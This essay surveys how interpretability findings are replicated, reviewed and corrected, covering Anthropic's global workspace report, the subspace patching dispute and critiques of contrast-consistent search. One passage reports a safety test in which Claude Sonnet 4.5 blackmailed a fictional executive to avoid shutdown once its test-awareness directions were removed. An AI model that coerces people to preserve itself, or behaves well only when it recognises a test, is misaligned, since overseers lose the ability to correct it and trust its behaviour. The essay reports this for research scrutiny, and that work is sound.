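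The forum post *Introspection or entropy* reached a more sceptical conclusion after tests on 14 open-weight models with between one billion and 235 billion parameters. The author injected concepts while asking the models either about injected thoughts or about simple facts, such as "Is the Earth flat?" If models detect injections, an injection should push them towards "yes" on the first question and have little effect on the second. On average, the two shifts were about the same, with a difference of 0.013 on the scale of the model's raw scores for each word (95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). The difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for one small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one.

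The author also injected one concept and asked about another, for example by injecting "masquerades" and asking whether the model detected a thought about oceans. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. The author's explanation is that an injection makes a model less certain of any answer, which moves a confident "no" towards "yes", and that the injected concept then makes its own name a likely next word.

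This explanation fits much of the data, though the results were messy when the author reversed the questions so that the correct factual answer was "yes". Averaging over all layers and strengths could also hide an effect that appears only at some of them, as the effect did for Lederman and Mahowald. The two studies differ on how an injection affects answers to simple factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald found that it made "yes" less likely relative to "no" in their models, the opposite of what the sceptical explanation predicts.

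A third attempt may be compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's results, although it seems to contradict them. An independent researcher tested Llama 3.1 405B with two of Lindsey's concepts, and it did not meet his full criteria for introspection in any of 400 trials. But the researcher injected the concepts at layers 70 to 100 of the model's 126, whereas Lederman and Mahowald had their best results at layer 30 and very few correct answers around layers 70 and 80. The researcher also used a compressed copy of the model to save money. It would have been hard to see that the results may be compatible if either study had reported only whether the replication "worked".

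The two larger studies both found little sign that open-weight models recognise *which* concept someone has injected, but they reached different conclusions about whether the models detect an injection at all. Neither study can establish how Claude produced Lindsey's 20%, but Anthropic could run the same tests on Claude. Asking Claude about one concept while injecting another would show whether it does better than the open models.

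### Organised replication and shared tools

Most of these replications happened because someone took an interest in a particular paper. Second Look Research, a small group that ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026, tries to replicate AI safety studies more systematically. Its published work includes experiments on how models use hints, how much hidden reasoning they can do while writing meaningless filler, and whether they can control their internal states when asked. The last is the closest to interpretability, and Lindsey's report included a similar experiment. The group also found that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those in the original study.

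Second Look Research hopes to rerun some of its replications whenever a new model comes out, for up to about $5,000 each. It planned to begin in autumn 2026 with one part-time undergraduate. This is sensible because findings can go out of date quickly, but so far the group has published little on the circuits and features that this field mostly studies.

The *Principles* post explains how a team like this might avoid hunting for bad papers. Its writer warns that anyone with a mandate to find failures will find them, and expects most replications to reveal no more than a couple of very minor problems. The proposed team would write new code from the paper's description, then look for missing baselines or limitations visible only in the original code. It would choose papers partly by how much other research and policy depend on them.

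Shared software has probably done more for interpretability so far. The open library *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs, displays them and lets users change features to test an explanation. Neuronpedia offers the same method in a web browser, and users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025. Few of these were replications, but they show how easy it has become to try the method on a new sentence. However, people who use the same library and trained transcoders will share any mistakes in them, so two matching graphs from tools that different teams wrote are stronger evidence than ten from one tool.

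### What gets in the way

The main obstacle to replication is that companies keep their most capable models closed. Outsiders can sometimes build a stand-in, as researchers did in December 2025 when they used Llama 3.3 70B to recreate a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden objective. A laboratory can also commission a replication, as happened with a report on a "global workspace" inside a language model. Otherwise, a reader has to assume that findings from small open models also hold for large closed ones.

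Secret training data and methods make this assumption harder to check. Lindsey found that the final stages of training strongly affected his results. Some older Claude models tended to decline the task, and unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better. If an open model fails the same test, outsiders cannot repeat Claude's training to find out whether a difference in training caused the failure. The original paper may also be in newer models' training data, which could change their answers.

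Replication can take a lot of storage and memory even when the model is open. Training a transcoder requires activations from a large amount of text. According to Lindsey and colleagues, storing activations for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes for a Llama model with only about a billion parameters. Most researchers therefore store a small batch at a time and replace it as they go. The memory needed for the largest part of a cross-layer transcoder also grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers roughly quadruples it. The method that Arora and colleagues used avoids these requirements because it needs no transcoder.

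Researchers get little credit for replications, which rarely lead to a full publication. The *Principles* post rejects paying volunteers a bounty for each replication, because the computing alone could cost thousands of dollars for even a minimal one. Second Look Research found that some authors' code was incomplete or used different settings from those in the paper, which adds to the work. It also found that writing up a replication could take longer than carrying it out.

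Nobody knows how many replications have failed, because researchers can drop a failed attempt without telling anyone. One reader of the *Principles* post suggested that AI companies must already replicate important findings before they use them. The writer doubted this and replied that outsiders never see the results anyway. A lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence that a finding is sound, especially if few people could have tested it.

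Informal publication can help because a blog post has room to report what didn't work. In the August 2025 account, the five organisations reported that extra training brought one transcoder's predictions closer to the original model's but slightly worsened its attribution graphs, whose score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. They abandoned the idea but published the numbers, so other teams can decide whether to try it again.

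## Can reviewers chosen by the laboratory replace a journal's referees?

Anthropic sometimes invites outside experts to comment on an interpretability report and publishes their signed assessments with it. In July 2026 it did this for a report comparing part of a language model's processing to conscious thought in people. The reviewers suggested experiments that Anthropic then ran, and one reviewer repeated part of the work on another model, which few journal referees would do. However, Anthropic chose the reviewers, and they could not stop publication.

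### Earlier invited comments

In 2019 Distill's editors invited researchers to comment on a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues about adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas's team had argued that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see. Distill published six comments with the team's replies, and some commenters had spent weeks repeating results and running new experiments. One commenter, Preetum Nakkiran, built adversarial examples that did not depend on such patterns. The team accepted this and replied that its main claim required only that some adversarial examples depend on them.

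Anthropic borrowed the format in 2022 for a report on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The team had demonstrated this in toy networks trained on artificial data. It invited comments from researchers with whom it had already discussed early results, and they described successful replications:

- Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research had repeated the basic demonstrations and the tests of when superposition appears. He added that the results of those tests looked quite different if the neurons used another activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output.
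- Tom McGrath of DeepMind had repeated the same two sets of experiments and worked out the smallest case exactly.
- Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI had reproduced plots of the basic results, of how features share space and of sudden jumps during training.
- Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, had repeated the basic results and the experiments on networks whose features tend to line up with single neurons.

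Anyone could train networks this small, so the commenters could test the claims directly. The main claims in 2026 were about Claude, whose internals outsiders cannot examine.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as many specialised systems that work separately and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that something with a similar function has developed in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

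They looked for activations that a model could put into words if someone asked. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

1. For one layer, they measure how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change the activations near the end of the model, both for the same token and for later ones. Mathematicians call the table of these rates of change a Jacobian.
2. They average the tables over many tokens in 1,000 passages of text, which gives a single table *J* for the layer.
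3. To read a new activation *h*, they calculate *W* · norm(*Jh*), where norm rescales the numbers and *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token.

The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to a word in one passage only by accident. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and so treats every layer as the last. It works well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones.

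The lens also gives each token a direction in the model's activations, so researchers can swap one concept for another. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

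Gurnee and colleagues call the activations they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. They claim that Claude can report what is in the J-space, change it on request, reason with it and use the same contents for different tasks, but does not need it for routine work. For example, when they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

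A more systematic test split Claude's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%. This is good evidence that the lens finds something special, because the larger part could easily have worked just as well.

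The effects were less reliable than the best examples suggest. Anthropic's announcement says that swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that across a wider set of such questions, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength.

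### How the reviewers changed the work

Anthropic published three commentaries, by seven people, on the same day as the report. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the research. Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, and their co-author Derek Shiller was about to join Eleos. Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

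Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, while Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They put findings that arrived after their first draft in a different typeface, so readers can see what they objected to and what Anthropic did next.

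Their first objection concerned "ignition". In people, a faint stimulus either enters consciousness or fades away, and the draft had not shown that the J-space fills in this all-or-none way. They proposed showing a model gradually stronger stimuli. The final report includes a similar experiment. The researchers blended the input numbers for two countries, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and put the blend into ordinary sentences. The experiment used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

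This is a real improvement, and the main measurement did not depend on the Jacobian lens. But the model's whole activation switched, not just the J-space part, which became sharp somewhat sooner. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier research that found such sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. Abrupt switching may therefore be a general property of these networks rather than a sign that information has entered a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache kept their heading, in which they write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

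Dehaene and Naccache also thought that the J-space held too much, and suspected that many of its active directions were different words for the same idea. Anthropic had estimated that about 25 directions were active at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. In later tests, Claude read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 soon appeared, including ones Claude had not read yet, which suggests that it was representing the category rather than remembering each animal. Readers of the final report can therefore see why 25 active directions are not 25 separate thoughts.

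Two more experiments adapted tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France direction from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected how well Claude named France when asked to, but it made Claude say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. In the second, Claude learned that a sequence beginning with "violin" always ended with "river". Preliminary results suggested that removing the J-space made "river" harder to predict only if other words separated it from "violin". Dehaene and Naccache consider this a promising direction for future work.

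A referee can ask for experiments like these, but referees and authors rarely go through several rounds of discussion in a few weeks. Still, Anthropic ran all of these tests itself, and readers can't tell whether it tried others that gave less favorable results. Dehaene and Naccache also have a stake in the outcome, because they call the finding a landmark that makes their own hypothesis testable in a machine. Dehaene acknowledges that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary, which reviews research on Claude.

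### Three claims under one title

The most useful criticism of the title came from Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** a model can report and reason with some of its representations but not others.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
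- **Global workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them, as the theory describes.

The reviewers found strong evidence for the first claim and some signs of the second, but the second did not convince them. For example, Anthropic had found attention heads that copy J-space contents from one token to another especially well, but because the scores were averages, each head might handle only a fragment of the J-space. The third claim requires separate modules, which Anthropic does not claim to have found.

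Butlin and his co-authors also noticed that the lens picks directions because they affect what the model says. This makes it less surprising that the directions influence many other parts of the model, possibly through unrelated mechanisms. The lens also has directions only for single tokens. If Claude's real workspace contains concepts that take several tokens to name, the capacity tests could have missed them and made the workspace look smaller than it is.

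They did not object to the term "global workspace", but someone who reads only the title could easily assume that Anthropic had established the third claim. They also called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but remained highly uncertain whether such models have any experiences.

### What Nanda's team repeated

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) was persuaded that models store intermediate steps in something like a working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens. He was "somewhat persuaded" that the lens is useful in practice. He offered no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace, which he considered the least interesting claim.

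Anthropic had sent him an advance draft. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, whom he was mentoring, he built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 25 short passages instead of 1,000. He wrote that they had replicated the core claims, but the individual results were mixed:

| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
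| Asking the model to hold something in mind | Moderate success |
| Looking for distinct groups of layers | Similar pattern, but less clean |
| Finding and swapping hidden steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Finding hidden steps in prompts with typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda blamed on a hard test and counted as a success |
| Facts that take two steps to recall | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden step |
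| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The result on two-step facts matters because Nanda had considered another explanation. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then look up its capital. But the directions for France and Paris may be so similar that changing one also changes the other. If so, the swap would not show that France was a separate step. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments on Claude, swapping the hidden step worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, and Nanda accepted that this made the other explanation unlikely. On Qwen he found the opposite. He thought his questions had been too easy, with too many closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

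Nanda had found Anthropic's experiments on two-step facts, poetry and arithmetic especially convincing, but his own team had the least success replicating them. He suggested that mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities might explain the failures in poetry and arithmetic. Both explanations are plausible, but until someone tests them, "replicated the core claims" seems too generous a summary for readers who won't look at the details. Nanda and Anthropic deserve credit for publishing those details.

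His list of repeated experiments also leaves out several of the report's main ones. It does not include removing the whole J-space to see which abilities survive, the safety tests, or the experiments on blended countries, 80-word lists and the attention heads that spread J-space contents.

One of those safety tests put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never tried to in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues concluded that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda pointed out that removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing such words, which would affect the rest of its answer. He thought that recognising the test probably did influence Claude's behaviour, but that this was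 hard to separate from the effect of not writing those words.

More generally, he expected the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would use it to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour and want other evidence to confirm them. His doubts deserve serious attention from anyone planning to cite a lens reading as proof of what a model intended, because he also called the paper "fantastic" and wanted to use the lens on Google's own models.

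### Critics Anthropic did not invite

Erik Hoel, who works on theories of consciousness, was much less impressed. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he objected to both the research and how Anthropic had presented it. He thought the report would probably never go through peer review, and complained that research was getting harder to tell apart from press releases. The report was also too long for an outside commentator to address all of it in time. The invited reviewers had more time because they saw drafts before publication.

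He mainly argues that the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on what the model says, then treated its connection with verbal reports as a discovery. If a theory defines consciousness as whatever a system can report, and reports are also the only evidence of consciousness, no observation can contradict the theory. He also notes that even the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure.

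Gurnee and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that they expected some relationship with verbal reports because of how they built the lens, but that the other properties surprised them. Some of their experiments could clearly have failed. For instance, swapping "Spanish" for "French" might have made Claude continue the passage in French. Hoel's argument is therefore stronger against using the J-space to detect consciousness, which Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to do, than against the finding that some representations matter more for reasoning. Hoel called their work an interesting paper on how reportable information may help with multi-step reasoning.

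His point about the layers was better supported. Gurnee and colleagues compared how the directions for different words relate to one another at each layer of Sonnet 4.5, and the layers fell into three blocks. They called the long middle block the workspace, but described its boundary with the last block as "somewhat post-hoc", meaning that they drew it after looking at the results. They also wrote that the change is more gradual in some models, and that it looks sharper than it should in their plot because they left out some layers.

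Hoel cited an analysis by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, who had apparently run Anthropic's code on a range of open-weight models and found no such sharp blocks. Hoel cautioned that the work was early and not an exact replication. But Nanda had also seen a messier pattern in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. He considered this broadly similar to Anthropic's result, while Hoel thought results like it might refute the claim about a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues had not said in advance how sharp the blocks had to be, so neither interpretation is clearly wrong.

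A commenter on Hoel's essay, writing as an AI researcher, questioned whether the finding was new. The commenter argued that any network that reasons in steps would keep intermediate results in a form that many of its parts can use, and that calling this a global workspace predicts nothing new. Several of the demonstrations do have precedents. *J-Space* notes that Anthropic had already described hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes in 2025. But the comparison with the brain led to some new tests, including the one with blended countries. The commenter did not discuss that test when writing that Anthropic could not show sharp ignition.

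Hoel also complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for a full replication. The company had published code and its experimental prompts, and offered a demonstration on open-weight models. This was enough for *J-Space* to include a small test on Google's Gemma 3 4B within a week. In that test, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" by layer 21 of 34, while the logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26. Journal publication would not necessarily have given outsiders access to Claude itself.

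### Compared with a journal

| | A typical journal | The global workspace report |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers? | An editor | Anthropic |
| Can they block publication? | They can recommend rejection, and the editor decides | No |
| Are their reports public? | Usually not | Three signed commentaries are |
| What can they examine? | The manuscript, and any code and data the authors provide | Drafts, with discussion and some new experiments on Claude |
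| Do they narrow the claims? | An editor can make this a condition of acceptance | They can suggest it, and Anthropic decides |

The invited reviewers had better access than most referees, though none of them describes running a test on Claude. Their signed commentaries are more useful to an outsider than a journal's acceptance, because the reviewers explain which claims they believed and why.

The choice of reviewers is a bigger weakness. All three commentaries were enthusiastic overall, and Anthropic's neuroscientific reviewers were two of the leading supporters of the theory it had used. An editor might well have asked them, but would probably have wanted a sceptic too. Gurnee and colleagues thank 23 people for comments on earlier versions, including Michael Graziano, who developed a rival theory, and Harvey Lederman, who had tested Anthropic's earlier claims about introspection. Only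 seven of these people published commentaries with the report. The others may have had nothing more to add, or may have raised objections that readers would want to know about.

The power to block publication would have mattered most for the title. An editor who had read Butlin's commentary could have insisted on "privileged representations" instead of "a global workspace". Journal referees do not always get such changes made, as the first two papers on rearrangements show, but Anthropic's reviewers could only put the narrower claim in a separate document, which fewer people will read.

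Anthropic could fix some of this without a journal. It could let an outside body choose some of the reviewers, offer to publish comments from everyone who read a draft, and put a table of failed and partial replications in the report, next to the claims they affect.

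## Do public critiques and corrections find and fix errors?

Public critics have exposed serious problems in two well-known interpretability methods, one for locating a concept in a model's activations and one for finding out what a model knows. In both cases, researchers raised the problem on a forum before anyone analyzed it in a longer paper. They mostly objected to the interpretation of the measurements, not to the measurements themselves. Critics have had less success getting errors corrected where later readers will see it.

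### How an unused direction can look important

Activation patching usually replaces all the numbers that a component holds. But a concept may correspond to a single direction in those numbers, so researchers also patch along one direction and leave the rest alone. If *a* and *b* are a component's activations on two inputs and *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from the first input into the second changes *b* to

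*b* + ((*a* − *b*) · *v*) *v*.

The part in the outer brackets measures how much the two activations differ along *v*.

In 2023 Georg Lange, Aleksandar Makelov and Neel Nanda warned on LessWrong that patching a subspace of a model's activations can appear to work on a component that the model isn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) then gave the full argument.

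Two numbers are enough to show the problem. Suppose that *x*₁ is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model reads it. Suppose also that *x*₂ drives the output but is 0 on every normal input. Patching *x*₁ alone has no effect, because nothing reads it. Patching *x*₂ alone has no effect either, because it is the same for both inputs. But a researcher might patch along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from an input with the feature, (1, 0), into one without it, (0, 0):

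1. The activations differ by (1, 0), which amounts to 1/√2 along the diagonal.
2. Multiplying 1/√2 by *v* gives (0.5, 0.5), so the patch adds 0.5 to both numbers.
3. *x*₂ is now 0.5 instead of 0, and the output changes.

Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the component carries the feature to it. Patching both numbers completely would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, so patching one direction can change the output even when patching the whole component does not.

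Makelov and his co-authors found a real case in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task. The model picks the right name based on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes this order. DAS trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They searched the block of neurons in layer 8, which earlier research had not found to matter for the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output.

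| What the team patched | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The percentages show how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, while patching one direction among them removed nearly half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model doesn't use, a problem that did not occur in the residual stream.

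Each block of neurons in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons feeding into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the independent directions cannot affect anything later. In the refereed version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add a kind of null baseline by replacing the block's parameters with random ones. They could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. A successful search in these neurons is therefore weak evidence of what the block has learned.

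The team saw a stronger version of the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. For 40 pairs of facts, they used DAS to find a direction that would make the model give the wrong answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This worked at many layers, even though patching all the neurons there had a negligible effect. This may explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

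### The reply from the people who built the method

In January 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regarded the effects as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. They argued that if a patch can switch on an unused pathway, that is a fact about the network, and a good method ought to find it.

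Wu and Geiger's team also argued that the critics' test would reject correct explanations. Their example was a tiny network that Makelov's team had used. It turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which always equals *x*. The third number carries the signal. They took that direction, removed the part that does not affect the output, and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output rose to 1.8 instead of 5, so the critics' test would classify even the correct direction as an illusion.

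However, the patching formula in this calculation requires a direction of length 1. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale what remained. They acknowledged in a footnote that Makelov's code did, and wrote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Rescaling actually makes the illusion disappear, because patching along the rescaled direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives exactly 5. The rescaled test also passes the misleading direction in this network. Because the network has only one output, the part of any direction that affects the output always lies along the same line. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2.

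Their objections to the experiments were stronger. The direction in the layer 8 neurons flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything relevant. They added that the percentages in the table can be large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as removing about half of the preference. Makelov's team had already defended its measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points are fair, and readers could weigh them because the original paper reported both measures.

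The experiment on facts had a more basic weakness, which was that the critics trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction may simply mean "give this answer" and would probably fail on any other fact. They wanted many training examples and separate test examples, as is standard in machine learning.

Neither side disputed the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the Mary-and-John task, and the direction they found flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%.

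### What the exchange settled

Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also became a co-author of the refereed paper, which ICLR published in 2024. In that version, Makelov and colleagues concede part of the objection about facts by saying that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset". This statement does not appear in the original abstract or introduction. They kept the experiment and the word "illusion" in the title.

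The dispute over that word is partly about which parts of a network count as natural units. Makelov's team had acknowledged that in the tiny network, describing the same three numbers along different axes makes the misleading direction look like the correct one. They replied that doing this in a real model would require mixing the neurons with the residual stream, which most researchers treat as separate. Treating them as separate is a reasonable convention, but experiments on GPT-2 cannot prove it right.

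Makelov and colleagues' practical advice was easier to accept. They recommended patching in places like the residual stream, which all the information has to pass through, and checking a direction by means other than its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), by another team, gives this as its reason for patching in the residual stream. The team also chose its directions without trying to maximise the patch's effect.

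A more general explanation did not appear until November 2026. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) splits an activation into perpendicular parts and proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the layer 8 neurons, patching the whole gave −8% and patching one direction gave 46.7%, so the rest should account for roughly −55%.

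DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training score keeps improving as the effect grows. In a test with film reviews on six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions just before the output. Patching along one of these directions moved the answer between 2.0 and 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. This result held across fourteen models.

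Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the size of a learned effect can't by itself establish that a direction carries a concept. This matters beyond the original dispute because researchers had been treating a larger effect as better evidence. On one public benchmark, the typical score for DAS was two to three times that for patching the whole activation. Three years after the forum post, Tanyel and Ayvaz still describe the "dormant pathway" interpretation as disputed, but researchers can use their comparison without agreeing on that interpretation.

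### A method for finding what a model knows

In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues posted a paper on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which ICLR accepted for 2023. It was meant to find a model's knowledge without anyone telling the method which answers are right. That would be valuable if models came to know things that people cannot check. CCS works as follows:

1. Write two versions of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
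2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, do the same for "No", and rescale, so that the last word is less obvious.
3. Train a probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true. Training minimises the sum, over all questions, of

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

This quantity is the loss. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Its second term keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns's team expected few features other than truth to fit this pattern.

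Any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize the loss. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question contains the letter *z* and 0 if it does not, and set *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*. The first term is (*h* − *h*)², which is zero. The second is the square of the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, which is also zero because one of them is always zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by detecting only whether a question contains a *z*.

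Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for every such property. They also proved that an existing CCS probe can be modified to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. For the second proof they used a corrected loss, because the original penalised a probe twice as much for calling both versions true as for calling both false.

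Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A simple probe might be unable to represent most of them, and training might favour truth for some other reason, so the team also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained 50 CCS probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

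Those words are unlikely to appear in real data, so the prompt in a second experiment instead included the opinion of a character called Alice on each review. Again, the probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. A third experiment described only Alice's general attitude, and nearly half the CCS probes learned to predict her view of the examples that attitude applied to. For a model further trained to follow instructions, the second experiment gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

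The methods still scored well with ordinary prompts, so the accuracy that Burns's team had measured largely held up, although their explanation for it did not. As in the dispute over rearrangements, the measurements fit an explanation that the referees had not been asked to judge.

### What the forum critics had already noticed

Farquhar and colleagues credit two forum critics. Scott Emmons had observed that a standard statistical technique, which finds the direction along which the pairs differ most, performed about 97–98% as well as CCS, according to the original paper's figures. This suggested that CCS's performance came mostly from writing questions in pairs, with little contribution from its special loss. Fabien Roger had compared CCS with probes whose parameters were random, a baseline that Farquhar's team adopted.

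Roger's post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, is friendly. He called the research direction promising but thought people "often got a bit carried away" with what the experiments had shown, and he thanked two of the original authors for answering many questions. A referee could have made Emmons's point from the numbers in the manuscript, but it became public through a forum post.

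Another forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, reported that CCS and similar methods can fail when "yes" and "no" are not correct about equally often. The original experiments all used balanced data, so they did not expose this limitation. CCS is supposed to work without known answers, but without them users cannot tell whether their data are balanced.

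*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a workshop paper by Bashkansky et al. (2023), replicated and extended two other teams' work on CCS, including a way to improve its poor results on models that generate text one token at a time. Later research has produced better versions of CCS but no reliable fix. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., February 2026) tested CCS and several alternatives under less convenient conditions. Roger, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

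Some tests used mathematics problems in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, or one solution had extra punctuation. Others used training data in which 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe, as might happen when looking for rare attacks. Others mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining several methods helped only partly.

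Public criticism worked well in this case. Within about a year of the original preprint, readers had found a simpler explanation for the scores, a missing baseline and an unstated assumption, and Farquhar's team had proved that the central argument was wrong. A much broader set of tests later included one critic's concerns.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Some revisions come from the researchers themselves. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, which it had spent a lot of effort developing. Simple probes on the ordinary activations detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, especially on kinds of data not in the training set. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

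In early December 2025 the team went further and announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and judge progress by "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for those problems. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new methods only if those fail.

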